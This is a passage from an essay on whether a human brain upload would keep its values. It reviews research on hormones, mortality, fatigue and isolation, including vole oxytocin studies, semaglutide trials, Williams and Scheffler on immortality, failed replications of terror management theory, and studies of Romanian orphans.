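An upload's brain would have developed with oxytocin and might then lose it. In that respect it would be more like the brain of a normal vole given a blocking drug than that of an edited vole. The edited voles are good evidence that attachment is possible without oxytocin signalling, but weaker evidence that an adult brain could suddenly lose that signalling and carry on as before.

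Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley reports that a later study of the edited voles, by Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues in 2025, found subtler problems with friendship. Normal voles came to prefer a companion after about a day together, but edited ones took up to a week. When the researchers put established companions into a set of connected rooms with other voles, normal animals stayed near their friends at first, while edited ones mixed with everyone. Edited females pressed a lever more for a mate than for a stranger, but no more for a friend than for a stranger. They were also less aggressive towards strangers. Beery concludes that oxytocin matters less for how sociable voles are than for "who they are social with".

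In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, as voles got to know each other. Females without the oxytocin receptor showed less interest in a new male, and the region responded less when they sniffed his hindquarters. Males without it showed more interest in a new female. Once the females had bonded, their brains responded to their partners much as normal females' brains did. The receptor seems to matter most at the start of a relationship, at least in females.

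More oxytocin does not always mean more attachment. In *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024) gave male voles a drug that activates the oxytocin receptor. The drug helped males form a preference for a female if they received it before spending four hours with her, but males who received it afterwards no longer clearly preferred her to a stranger. The researchers suggest that an active receptor normally signals that a companion is present, so a male on the drug may have less reason to seek out his partner. The second experiment used only 17 animals, and the study tested only males.

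A vole that huddles with its partner may have nothing like a person's loyalty, which also depends on promises, shared memories and the sort of person they want to be. Those might hold a marriage together even if oxytocin no longer helped. Human experiments with oxytocin nasal sprays provide limited evidence on this, because researchers disagree about how much of the hormone reaches the brain.

### A gut hormone and the wish for a drink

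After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps people feel full. It lasts only minutes in the blood, but drugs such as semaglutide activate the same receptors for days, and people who take them usually eat less and lose weight. Some patients with diabetes or obesity unexpectedly reported that they had also lost interest in alcohol.

In the first randomised trial to follow this up, 127 people with alcohol use disorder took a weekly injection of the GLP-1 drug exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks. Only 58 completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026). The drug did not reduce heavy drinking overall, though it may have helped patients with obesity. It also weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to pictures of alcohol.

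Results with semaglutide have been more encouraging. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026) reports that low doses in one trial reduced weekly craving, drinks per drinking day, and how much people drank when offered alcohol in a laboratory. In that trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), patients on the drug lost about 5 percent of their weight. Their depression scores did not change compared with placebo, so a general drop in mood probably doesn't explain why they drank less.

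*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from September 2026, adds that later semaglutide trials have found fewer days of heavy drinking and fewer harmful consequences, though not every measure improved. It is still unclear whether the drug makes alcohol less rewarding, whether weight loss contributes, or whether people drink less because they feel slightly sick.

For most of these patients, the drug probably brought their desires closer to their values. A woman who enters a trial because she wants to drink less already values sobriety, her health or her family's trust, and the injection makes it easier to act on that. The effect is less clear for someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight and no longer cares for the long dinners with wine she used to enjoy with her sister. If she keeps up the dinners and orders water, she has lost only a taste for wine, but she may have lost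 more if she stops seeing her sister. The trials counted drinks and measured craving, which can't distinguish these cases.

The effect on alcohol also suggests that adjusting an upload's hormones one at a time could change more than intended. An engineer who raised the GLP-1 signal so that the upload never felt hungry might also change her interest in other pleasures.

### Hormones before birth

Researchers can't ethically experiment with hormones on unborn children, so the best evidence on how hormones affect development comes from an inherited condition called congenital adrenal hyperplasia. The adrenal glands lack an enzyme they need to make cortisol and, starting in the womb, produce large amounts of testosterone-like hormones instead. Doctors usually start treatment soon after birth, which brings these hormones much closer to normal, so girls with the condition are exposed to unusually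 high levels mainly before birth.

On average, these girls play more with toys that boys usually choose than other girls do. As teenagers and adults, they tend to be more interested in jobs that involve things rather than people. Most identify as female and most are attracted to men, though more of them than usual are attracted to women. An interest in machines can determine a person's career and what she takes pride in, even though it is not a value in the way honesty is.

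The girls also grow up with a medical condition that their parents know about, and some have surgery, so hormones may not explain every difference. Similar effects have been harder to find in the general population. Many researchers have used the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers to estimate testosterone before birth, but Dreber and colleagues note that others seriously doubt this method. They cite a study that measured testosterone directly in umbilical cord blood. Neither this measurement nor finger length predicted people's later economic preferences. Early hormones may therefore influence people's interests without much affecting how generous or trusting they are.

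### What an upload would need from her makers

If hormones shaped an adult's values before birth or at puberty, her upload would keep those values. But if the makers of an eleven-year-old's upload kept her hormones at a child's level, she might never develop an adult's sexual desire, however much she learned.

The makers would also have to know where each hormone comes from. The hypothalamus makes oxytocin, so a copy of the whole brain could supply its own if the model included how chemicals are released and spread. Testosterone and oestrogen come mostly from the sex organs, and the GLP-1 released after meals comes from the gut, so a body model would have to supply them at a pace that matched the speed of her brain.

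Suppose they got this wrong for an otherwise faithful copy of a married woman:

| Hormone supply | Drives and moods | Her marriage and old friendships | New relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Less sexual desire, unpredictable hunger, perhaps low energy | Probably intact at first, uncertain after years | Perhaps slower to form, if oxytocin is missing |
| Fixed at the levels on the day of the scan | No daily or monthly rhythm, and any stress that day might persist | Probably intact | Perhaps difficult if stress hormones stay high |
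| Altered on purpose | Could change a great deal, with side effects | Depends on the hormone and the dose | Could become easier, or less selective |

The fixed case could go wrong if the scan took place on a frightening day. Nuccio and colleagues describe experiments in which a stress hormone stopped female voles from forming new bonds but did not affect existing ones. If people are similar, a woman whose cortisol stayed at that day's level might still love her husband but find it unusually hard to grow close to anyone new. People who already knew her might take years to notice, because she would seem entirely herself to them.

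Altering hormones to improve her character would be even harder to judge. If her makers raised her oxytocin to make her kinder, she might become more devoted to her friends and colder to strangers, since the voles without the receptor were less hostile to strangers. Or she might seek out her friends less, like the male voles that received the drug after they had paired. The evidence gives no reason to expect a general increase in kindness.

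The evidence gives some reason to hope that an uploaded woman could adjust her sexual desire or appetite without ceasing to care about people. It is fairly clear that desire and appetite need hormones to persist, but nobody has shown the same for love or honesty in humans. However, desire can help keep a couple seeking each other's company. If she turned hers off, her affection for her husband might be unchanged that week but weaker ten years later, and trials that last an hour or a few months could not detect this.

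Doyle and colleagues say it is unclear whether the psychological changes of hormone therapy reverse when people stop taking it. An upload's makers could test whether her changes reverse by restoring her old hormone levels. If she had grown distant from her husband and then felt drawn back to him within a few weeks, the hormone had probably been sustaining part of her love. If she did not, the years apart might have changed what her brain had learned to want, and restoring the hormone would not be enough to undo that.

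## Whether mortality and tiredness shape what people value

People live for perhaps eighty years and tire after about sixteen hours awake. An upload could escape both limits if she had backups and her makers removed her fatigue, even if they reproduced her hormones exactly. Some of her values might then stop making sense because they depend on having limited time or energy. Or she might keep the same values but rank them differently, as a family that comes into money buys different things without changing its tastes.

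### Williams on running out of reasons to live

Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its heroine from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams explains Elina's condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Someone who wants a tooth filled wants it only if she is going to go on living, but a wish to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up can itself be a reason to go on living. Williams calls the second kind categorical. Elina has no categorical desires left, and Williams thinks this would eventually happen to anyone, because a person with a settled character finds only a limited range of things worth doing and will at some point have done them all. The person's character could change so that new things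 appealed to them, but then the life ahead might have little to do with the aims that make them want to survive now.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reply that only some pleasures wear out. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again, but people return to good food, music and sex throughout their lives. Projects directed at other people or the world need not run out either. Medical researchers would keep facing new diseases, and by the time an immortal reader had finished every interesting novel, other people would have written more. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and those who agree with him assume that life offers a fixed number of things worth doing.

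They also quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. This example works less well for an upload. People enjoy water every day because they keep getting thirsty, and in Keramati and Gutkin's model, plain water doesn't reward an animal that isn't thirsty. If an upload's makers removed her thirst, hunger and sexual desire, she would lose some of the most dependable repeatable pleasures and have to rely more on music, friendship and physics, which don't obviously depend on a bodily shortage.

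Memory matters too, since an experience feels repetitive only to someone who remembers having it before. Williams imagined immortals who forget nothing. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) points out that a longer life doesn't require a better memory. If memories fade slowly, as they do now, a favourite restaurant could seem new every few hundred years. Giving an upload perfect recall might therefore be bad for her.

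But forgetting, which would cure the boredom, would also change what a person values in a way that boredom does not. Greene imagines a long-lived philosophy professor who knows that she will one day be unable to remember the people she now cares about. She may still be affectionate by then, but she can't go on valuing a particular husband she has forgotten.

Fischer goes further in *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. Thomas Nagel imagines choosing every week between living another week and dying painlessly, and Fischer says he would always choose the week, even if he had no projects left. He compares such a life to a dull transatlantic flight with only crosswords and airline meals for entertainment, which few passengers would want to end in an explosion. He may be right that such a life is worth choosing, but it is a bleak answer to the question of what an upload would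 value. A woman who lived only for crosswords and snacks would have lost most of her values, even if she was glad to be alive.

### Whether valuing needs scarce time

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a different reason to doubt that immortals could value things as we do. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that health and safety matter to us because we can lose them, and that decisions matter because time spent on one thing can't be spent on another. He adds that life has stages, each with its own tasks. He concludes that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all." He doesn't think this should make people cheerful about dying. The abstract of his paper *Fear, Death, and Confidence* describes fear of death as reasonable, but also presents our deaths as necessary for confidence in the value of what we do.

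In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Ferrero (2015) accepts that choices need scarcity but denies that scarcity depends on death. He pictures a life as a walk through a garden of forking paths. A choice causes a permanent loss if it closes off a path that nothing later can replace. Someone who lived forever would still face such losses if the paths kept dividing and she could not go back. A mortal might face none if all her options were equivalent or kept recurring, mistakes did her no harm, and she had time to try everything before she died.

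Ferrero also describes people who don't have to die but can. They might live forever with enough skill and luck, and they have more to lose than we do because a fatal accident could deprive them of an endless future. An upload with backups would be in this position. Her backups could survive a fire in one building, but a war, a bankrupt hosting company or a hostile government could still destroy every copy.

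Copying and restoring threaten scarcity more than long life does. An upload who can't decide between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon could send a copy to each, and an upload who regrets a quarrel could restart from the previous day's backup. Even so, the copy in Lisbon never lives the years in Oslo, and the sister she insulted still remembers the quarrel. Her choices will still have permanent consequences as long as they affect people who live only once.

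Greene suggests that immortals could also care about time simply by preferring good things sooner. Suppose an immortal woman plans a celebration that will get 2 percent better for every year she puts it off. If she doesn't mind waiting, next year is always the better choice and she never celebrates. If she discounts future pleasures by 3 percent a year, a year's delay multiplies the value of the celebration by

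1.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.99

Waiting now makes it slightly worse, so she holds it this year. Greene thinks this kind of preference might be rational for an infinite being, although philosophers often criticise it in people.

He also quotes Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they barely understand that they will die. This is good evidence that people can start to value things without having their own deaths in mind, but weaker evidence that adults could go on valuing things this way for a thousand years.

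Greene's most useful example for uploads is an immortal who devotes herself to people who will die, so her time with them is short. Similarly, an upload whose mother is 85 has perhaps ten more birthdays to spend with her, however many backups the upload keeps.

### Whether valuing needs other people to live on

Scheffler (2012) makes a separate claim about death, which concerns other people's lives. In *The Afterlife*, he asks his audience to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after each of them dies. He expects that few people would say they don't care because they won't be there to see it.

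Much of their horror would be for their children and friends, who would die suddenly. But Scheffler thinks people would also lose interest in much of their own work. The most vulnerable projects are those that may succeed only in the distant future and those that matter because they would help many people over a long time. Cancer research is an example of both. He also expects apathy to spread in another case, where nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile and will end with the people now alive.

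He contrasts this with how people live now. Those who don't believe in heaven know they will die, yet they still fall in love, build careers and argue about politics. He concludes that, in this respect, people depend more on the survival of strangers than on their own. He says he would rather die early than live on as the only person left on earth, because almost nothing would matter in such a world, and he doesn't claim to be unusually altruistic.

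Scheffler says that these are conjectures about how people would react, and he claims only to describe his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them. People do sometimes work hard on things that nobody will ever see.

If he is right, this claim applies to an upload with backups much more than the claim about scarce time does. She can lose many things besides her life, so having plenty of time need not make it worthless. But she would still need other people to find her own projects worthwhile, even if she never needed them for food or protection. Hobbes leaves out this kind of need when he calculates what a person loses by cheating. This need would give a powerful upload a reason to keep humanity going.

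The protection is incomplete, however. Other uploads might be enough company for her to keep feeling that things matter after biological humanity ends. Scheffler also warns that believing in a personal afterlife can make people accept the disappearance of life on earth too easily, and having backups might affect an upload in the same way.

An upload's long future could also create a new problem. Scheffler recalls the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most people ignore this prospect, and Scheffler suspects that they can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters. An upload who expected to live that long might have to take the prospect into account.

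### Reminders of death

*Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes terror management theory as the view that people control the terror of knowing they will die through shared cultural beliefs, self-esteem and close relationships. Culture may promise literal immortality, such as heaven, or symbolic immortality through a family, a nation or other people's memories. If the theory is right, the fear of death partly sustains patriotism and the wish for a legacy, and an upload who felt safe might gradually lose them.

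*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about their own death, while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or attacks their country. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their country more strongly. A 2010 analysis of the published studies put the average effect of death reminders at about 0.8 standard deviations. If that were correct, a randomly chosen person who had been reminded of death would respond more defensively than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 72% of the time.

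*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people at 21 laboratories. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others designed their own version. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.17. At that size, a person from the experimental group would score higher than a person from the control group in about 52 of 100 random pairings. The project aimed to test whether the original researchers' advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but it found no reliable effect with or without that advice.

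Supporters of the theory objected that the result depended on which participants the team had counted. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) therefore analysed an earlier version of the data in many ways, varying the included studies and the starting assumptions. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

Smaller replications have also failed. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) tested 128 volunteers and found no evidence that thoughts of death make people prefer an essay that describes humans as distinct from animals. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States. The researchers measured patriotism, willingness to help others and, in Norway, support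 for democratic values.

According to a subtler version of the theory, death reminders strengthen whichever social norm a person has in mind, so someone thinking about generosity becomes more generous. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and found an average effect of 0.34. After they corrected for journals tending to publish successes and researchers tending to choose favourable analyses, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

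The reminders do at least make people think about death. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed this with 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Thoughts of death came to mind more readily straight after the reminder than after a delay. This is awkward for the theory, because its experiments usually include a delay. But one long-standing critic of the theory reports finding the usual effects more than a dozen times in his own laboratory, so the question is not fully settled.

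The failed replications remove what seemed to be good evidence that fear of death supports people's values, but they don't show that mortality has no influence. The experiments compared people who had just written about death with people who had written about something else. Both groups knew they would die, so the results don't show what an upload that didn't expect to die would value.

### When time seems short

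The psychologist Laura Carstensen has studied how people's goals change with the time they think they have left, which is closer to an upload's situation. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a long future seek knowledge and new contacts that may be useful later, while those who expect a short one prefer what is emotionally meaningful now, particularly time with people they already love.

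Older people tend to prefer familiar company, but they differ from the young in many ways besides having less time left. In *Choosing Social Partners* (1990), Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen addressed this by changing how much time people imagined they had with those around them. They asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close family member, a new acquaintance who seemed to have much in common with them, or a writer whose book they had read. Older people mostly chose family, while younger people showed no such preference. But when younger people imagined soon moving across the country alone, they favoured family as well.

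Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz tried the opposite change in *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999), asking people to imagine that a medical advance would give them twenty more healthy years than they had expected. Older people's preference for family largely disappeared. The researchers also surveyed people in Hong Kong around the time Britain returned the territory to China in 1997. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before, younger people did too. A year after the handover, the difference between the age groups had returned.

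In these studies, people's priorities shifted in both directions, sometimes within minutes, as we would expect if they kept their values and merely adjusted to the time available. A woman who imagines twenty extra years and chooses to meet an author rather than her sister still loves her sister, and may think she can see her next week.

An upload who always felt that she had plenty of time might keep putting off old friends until next week and choosing new people instead. After a century, the old friendships could have faded although she never decided to end them. The studies don't show whether this would happen, because their questions were mostly about a single imaginary half hour. The house move and the handover suggest that people respond to any ending, not only to death, so an upload who kept in mind that her biological friends were ageing might continue to put them first.

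### Hungry judges and exhausted willpower

Tiredness limits what people can do in a day, as mortality limits what they can do in a lifetime. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, seemed to show that tiredness also affects judges' decisions. The study examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break for food, the share returned to about 65 percent.

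But the order of the cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported that prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break and were less likely to succeed. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that how judges plan their sessions could also explain part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals. Hunger or fatigue may have had some effect, but it was probably much smaller than it appears from the figures. When Jan Häusser and colleagues tested hunger directly in *Acute Hunger Does Not Always Undermine Prosociality* (2019), they found no reliable sign that it makes people less cooperative.

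Many psychologists once explained such results by ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested this with 3,531 people at 36 laboratories. Half the participants did a task that demanded self-control and half did an easier version, then everyone took another test of self-control. The groups differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. A few minutes of effort therefore does not seem to reduce self-control much, though the result may not apply to people who have worked all day or lost a night's sleep.

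### Lost sleep and a long day's work

Sleep loss has clearer effects. In *Sleep Loss Leads to the Withdrawal of Human Helping* (2022), Eti Ben Simon and colleagues asked 24 people how willing they would be to help in everyday situations, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. Most were less willing after the sleepless night, whether the person in need was a stranger or someone close to them. Brain scans also showed less activity in regions that people use to think about other minds. In a second study, the team followed more than 100 people for several days and found that they were less inclined to help after nights of poor sleep.

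The third study used records of over three million charitable donations in the United States. Donations fell by about 10 percent in the days after the clocks went forward, when many people lose an hour of sleep. There was no such fall in states that don't change their clocks. The first two studies relied on what people said they would do, and the donation records don't show who slept badly, but all three results are consistent with sleep loss making people less generous.

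A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably still need sleep, so an upload whose makers kept her running without it might behave like someone who had been awake for a month, rather than become kinder. To free her from tiredness, they would have to simulate sleep or do artificially whatever sleep does for the brain. If they succeeded, she might be at her most considerate all the time.

In *A Neuro-Metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (2022), Antonius Wiehler and colleagues looked for the chemical basis of mental fatigue. Over more than six hours, 24 people did difficult memory and attention tasks while 16 others did easy versions. At intervals, both groups chose between smaller rewards that were quick or easy to get and larger ones that required more waiting or effort. By the end of the day, the hard-task group leaned more towards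 the quick or easy rewards. Brain scans that measure chemicals also showed signs that glutamate, which neurons use to signal to one another, had built up in part of that group's prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggest that the brain has to limit this build-up, which makes self-control harder as the day goes on.

The glutamate study was small, and it shows that glutamate and choices changed together, not that one caused the other. *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* (2025), by Grace Steward, Vivian Looi and Vikram Chib, supports the behavioural finding, though it did not measure glutamate. People tired by a memory task became more likely to turn down larger rewards if earning them meant harder memory work.

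In all of these studies, tired people help less or settle for less, but none of the studies shows that their values change.

### Effort as the price of doing something else

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Robert Kurzban and colleagues argue that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing, rather than a resource running out. Long division feels effortful because it occupies attention and short-term memory, which could be used to plan a holiday instead. Looking at a tree doesn't, because the parts of the brain that handle vision can't be used to plan holidays.

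This would explain why a dull report gets harder to read when a phone buzzes, even though the reader has no less energy than a second earlier. It would also explain why people who seem exhausted can often carry on when offered more money.

Kurzban's account and Wiehler's are compatible, since work can have a chemical cost as well as keeping a person from doing other things. Let B be the value of carrying on with a task, A the value of the best alternative, and M the cost of fatigue. Then

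advantage of carrying on = B − A − M

| Situation | B | A | M | Advantage | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological worker, morning | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Carries on |
| The same worker, evening | 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 | Stops |
| Upload without fatigue | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Carries on |
| The same upload when a friend calls for help | 10 | 12 | 0 | −2 | Stops to help |

The upload never tires, but she can still attend to only one demanding thing at a time, so doing one task means putting off others. Running her a thousand times faster lets her do more in a day, but she still has to choose what to do next. If she makes a copy to answer the friend, the copy uses computing time that could have gone to something else. She would give up almost nothing only if computing power and copying were unlimited, and even then the friend might want to talk to her rather than a copy.

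An employer might want to remove an uploaded worker's feeling of effort to make her a better worker. On Kurzban's account, this would be riskier than removing her fatigue, because the feeling of effort draws her attention to other things she cares about. Without it, she might finish the accounts while her friend waited, even though she valued her friend as much as before.

### Values that need an ending

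Most values don't require a finite life or a tired body. An immortal can tell the truth, enjoy a friend's success or wonder how birds navigate. A few values are more closely tied to limits, though they often require something other than death.

| Value | What gives it a point | What an upload with backups would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Something to lose | Pain if she can feel it, memories since her last backup, her rights, and people she loves |
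| Urgency | A chance that will pass | Other people's deaths, deadlines and choices she can't undo |
| Perseverance | The pull of something else | Limited attention and computing time |
| Legacy | A future that she leaves to others | Only what she chooses to give up |

Everyday courage would change the most. An uploaded firefighter with a backup risks losing only a few hours of memory when she enters a burning house, and people might reasonably admire her less than a biological colleague who does the same. She would still need courage to oppose a government that could delete every copy of her. Her sense of urgency would come mostly from other people, so it would last as long as she cared about someone who had little time left.

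Legacy depends most directly on the end of a person's own life. Scheffler describes wills as a way to keep looking after people and things when we can no longer do it ourselves. An upload who founded a school could run it for centuries. She might care about the pupils as much as any founder, but she would never have to trust anyone else with the school, and her successors would take over only if she chose to step aside.

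## Whether isolation and power change how people treat others

An upload could keep her sleep, hormones and sense of urgency and still stop needing anyone. People who hold the third position expect this to make her worse, because needing people taught her to be good, keeps her good or merely stops her from behaving badly. Researchers can't test this by removing a living person's need for others, but they can study children who grew up without a carer of their own, adults who spent long periods alone, and people with enough money or power to ignore what others think of them.

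### Children without a carer of their own

Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian state kept abandoned infants in institutions where they had little food and hardly any individual attention. After his regime fell, British families adopted some of them. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed 165 Romanian adoptees into their twenties, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived. Their age on arrival depended largely on when the regime fell, so the late arrivals were probably not already a more troubled group.

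Children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out much like the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had more trouble with attention and communication, and were more often over-familiar with strangers, even after two decades in supportive families. Their social difficulties persisted into adulthood, although their low IQ scores had recovered by then. About a fifth of this group (15 people) had no serious problem at any age.

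An over-familiar adult may stand too close to someone she has just met or ask intrusive questions. Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2018), in *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, report such behaviour in 35 percent of the adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution and 6 percent of the British adoptees. They suggest that the behaviour may once have been useful, because an infant who approached every passing adult got more care. If so, it lasted some twenty years after the children stopped needing it, which makes it a very clear case of origin dependence. Over-familiar children could still love their parents. At age six, 53 percent of them had a secure attachment to their parents, compared with 79 percent of the others.

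The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is stronger evidence because it assigned children at random. Its researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of about 22 months, and drew names from a hat to choose half for foster care. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the team recruited 56 families and encouraged them to commit to the children. The other half received the usual care. Romanian policy then changed, and by age 18 all but 13 of that group had also moved to families. The trial therefore mostly compares children who joined families early with children who joined them later.

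| Average score | Never in an institution | Foster care | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from carers at 12 (0 to 24) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Over-familiarity with strangers at 12 (0 to 10) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Stories about getting help at 16 (1 to 7, higher is better) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The last row comes from Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*. They asked 121 teenagers to make up stories from prompts, such as a maths test that went badly, and scored how far the characters gave each other comfort and practical help. The difference in scores between foster care and usual care was small enough to be due to chance. Care quality at ages 8 and 12 predicted the scores better than care quality at two or three, as MacIntyre might expect if people go on learning from those they depend on. But the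 team rated early care from a 90-minute video and relied on staff who had known the families for years to judge later care, so the later ratings may simply have been more accurate.

A child can know how to help someone without wanting to. The project's closest measure of concern for others was a questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and empathy. In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) report that children who had lived in institutions scored higher at 12 than children who never had, and that foster care lowered boys' scores. The improvement seemed to come from carers responding when the boys were upset, and general warmth did not explain it.

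This result is fragile. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* that the two randomised groups did not differ in their average scores. The difference appeared in the number of children who scored above a cut-off, which those in usual care were about seven times as likely to exceed. Pasalich and colleagues also found two studies that looked for a link between callousness and time spent in care, and neither found one.

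Early care seems to shape how people approach one another, and weaker evidence suggests that it also shapes how much they care about one another. An upload of an adult who had an ordinary childhood would already have benefited from that care, but anyone who built a new mind from an infant's brain scan would also have to give it a childhood.

The Romanian children also complicate the idea that dependence makes people good. They depended completely on others, but when many of them cried, nobody came. If Humphreys and colleagues are right, a child learns little about kindness from being in need unless somebody responds.

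### Ten hours alone

Researchers have mostly studied whether people deprived of company come to want it more, which is a simpler question than whether adults need company to keep caring about others.

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) asked 40 sociable adults to spend ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After each session, they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers while in a brain scanner.

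Thirty-six of the 40 felt lonelier after the day alone. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast, and varied more from person to person. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly reports that people's desire for company rose with each hour alone, though going without food had almost twice as large an effect on the desire to eat.

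The brain scans are less clear than the paper's title suggests. Tomova's team looked at a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells. It responded more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting when they counted only the spots that had reacted most to reward and novelty in each person, but not when they used the region's anatomical boundaries. A program trained to tell from hungry people's brain activity whether they were looking at food or flowers could also tell social pictures from flowers after isolation, but it was right only 54 percent of the time and did about as well on an ordinary day.

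A day alone makes most people want company, and this desire resembles hunger in some ways. An upload whose brain was copied faithfully would probably feel it too, even if she could repair her own hardware and needed no practical help from anyone.

### Whether the want fades

Hunger grows until people eat, but the desire for company may not keep growing until people find it. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal research, reports that animals tend to be more sociable after less than a week of isolation, but that harmful effects appear after more than two weeks and then worsen. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, mice rushed to meet another mouse after a short time alone, then lost interest, as if they had had enough.

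In Tomova's experiment, people who were already lonely craved company less after ten hours alone than less lonely people did. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* takes this as a sign that something changes when short isolation turns into lasting loneliness. But the weaker craving could also come first, if people who don't much crave company see less of their friends and end up lonely.

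If the want does fade, the body's other regulated needs suggest one reason. Suppose a woman is used to ten hours of conversation a week and suddenly gets two, and that each month her setpoint moves a tenth of the way towards what she is getting. After n months

shortfall = 8 × 0.9ⁿ

She misses eight hours a week at first but only about two after a year. By then she would be nearly content, whereas the lonely people in the experiment craved company less but were unhappy about lacking it. It seems more likely that their need stayed the same while their motivation to meet it weakened.

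Either process would be bad for an isolated upload. She might stop looking for company after a year or two, when she most needed someone to tell her that she had changed.

### Solitary confinement and its selection problems

Prisons have isolated people for far longer than any experimenter could. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described severe symptoms, including hallucinations and panic, in 14 prisoners who were held in solitary confinement in Massachusetts and were suing the prison. The psychologist Craig Haney avoided a sample made up of litigants by interviewing 100 randomly chosen prisoners in an isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California. His paper *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003) reports that more than four in five had become socially withdrawn and nearly three quarters said their emotions had gone flat. Some had also come to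 fear contact with other people, though they had once wanted it.

Haney had no comparison group, and prisons tend to isolate men they already consider violent or disturbed. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues (2013) tried to deal with this in *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation*, which followed 247 men in Colorado for a year, some in solitary confinement and some not. On average the isolated men did not get worse. Critics replied that many of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, which would hide a difference. Studies of people who spend the winter in Antarctica have the opposite bias, because the stations screen applicants and nobody has to go.

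None of this research measured whether the prisoners still cared about other people. Better evidence on that comes from a single case, that of Christopher Knight, who lived alone in the woods of Maine for 27 years and hardly spoke to anyone. He survived by burgling holiday cabins about a thousand times. Michael Finkel, who interviewed him for *The Stranger in the Woods* (2017), found that he was ashamed of the thefts and had known each time that he was doing wrong. Although it hadn't stopped him from stealing, his sense of right and wrong had apparently survived decades with almost no human company.

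Isolation is also a poor model of independence. A man in solitary confinement has no company but relies on his guards for every meal. A powerful upload might have as much company as she wanted and rely on nobody, so people with power or money are a closer comparison.

### Power and wealth in the laboratory

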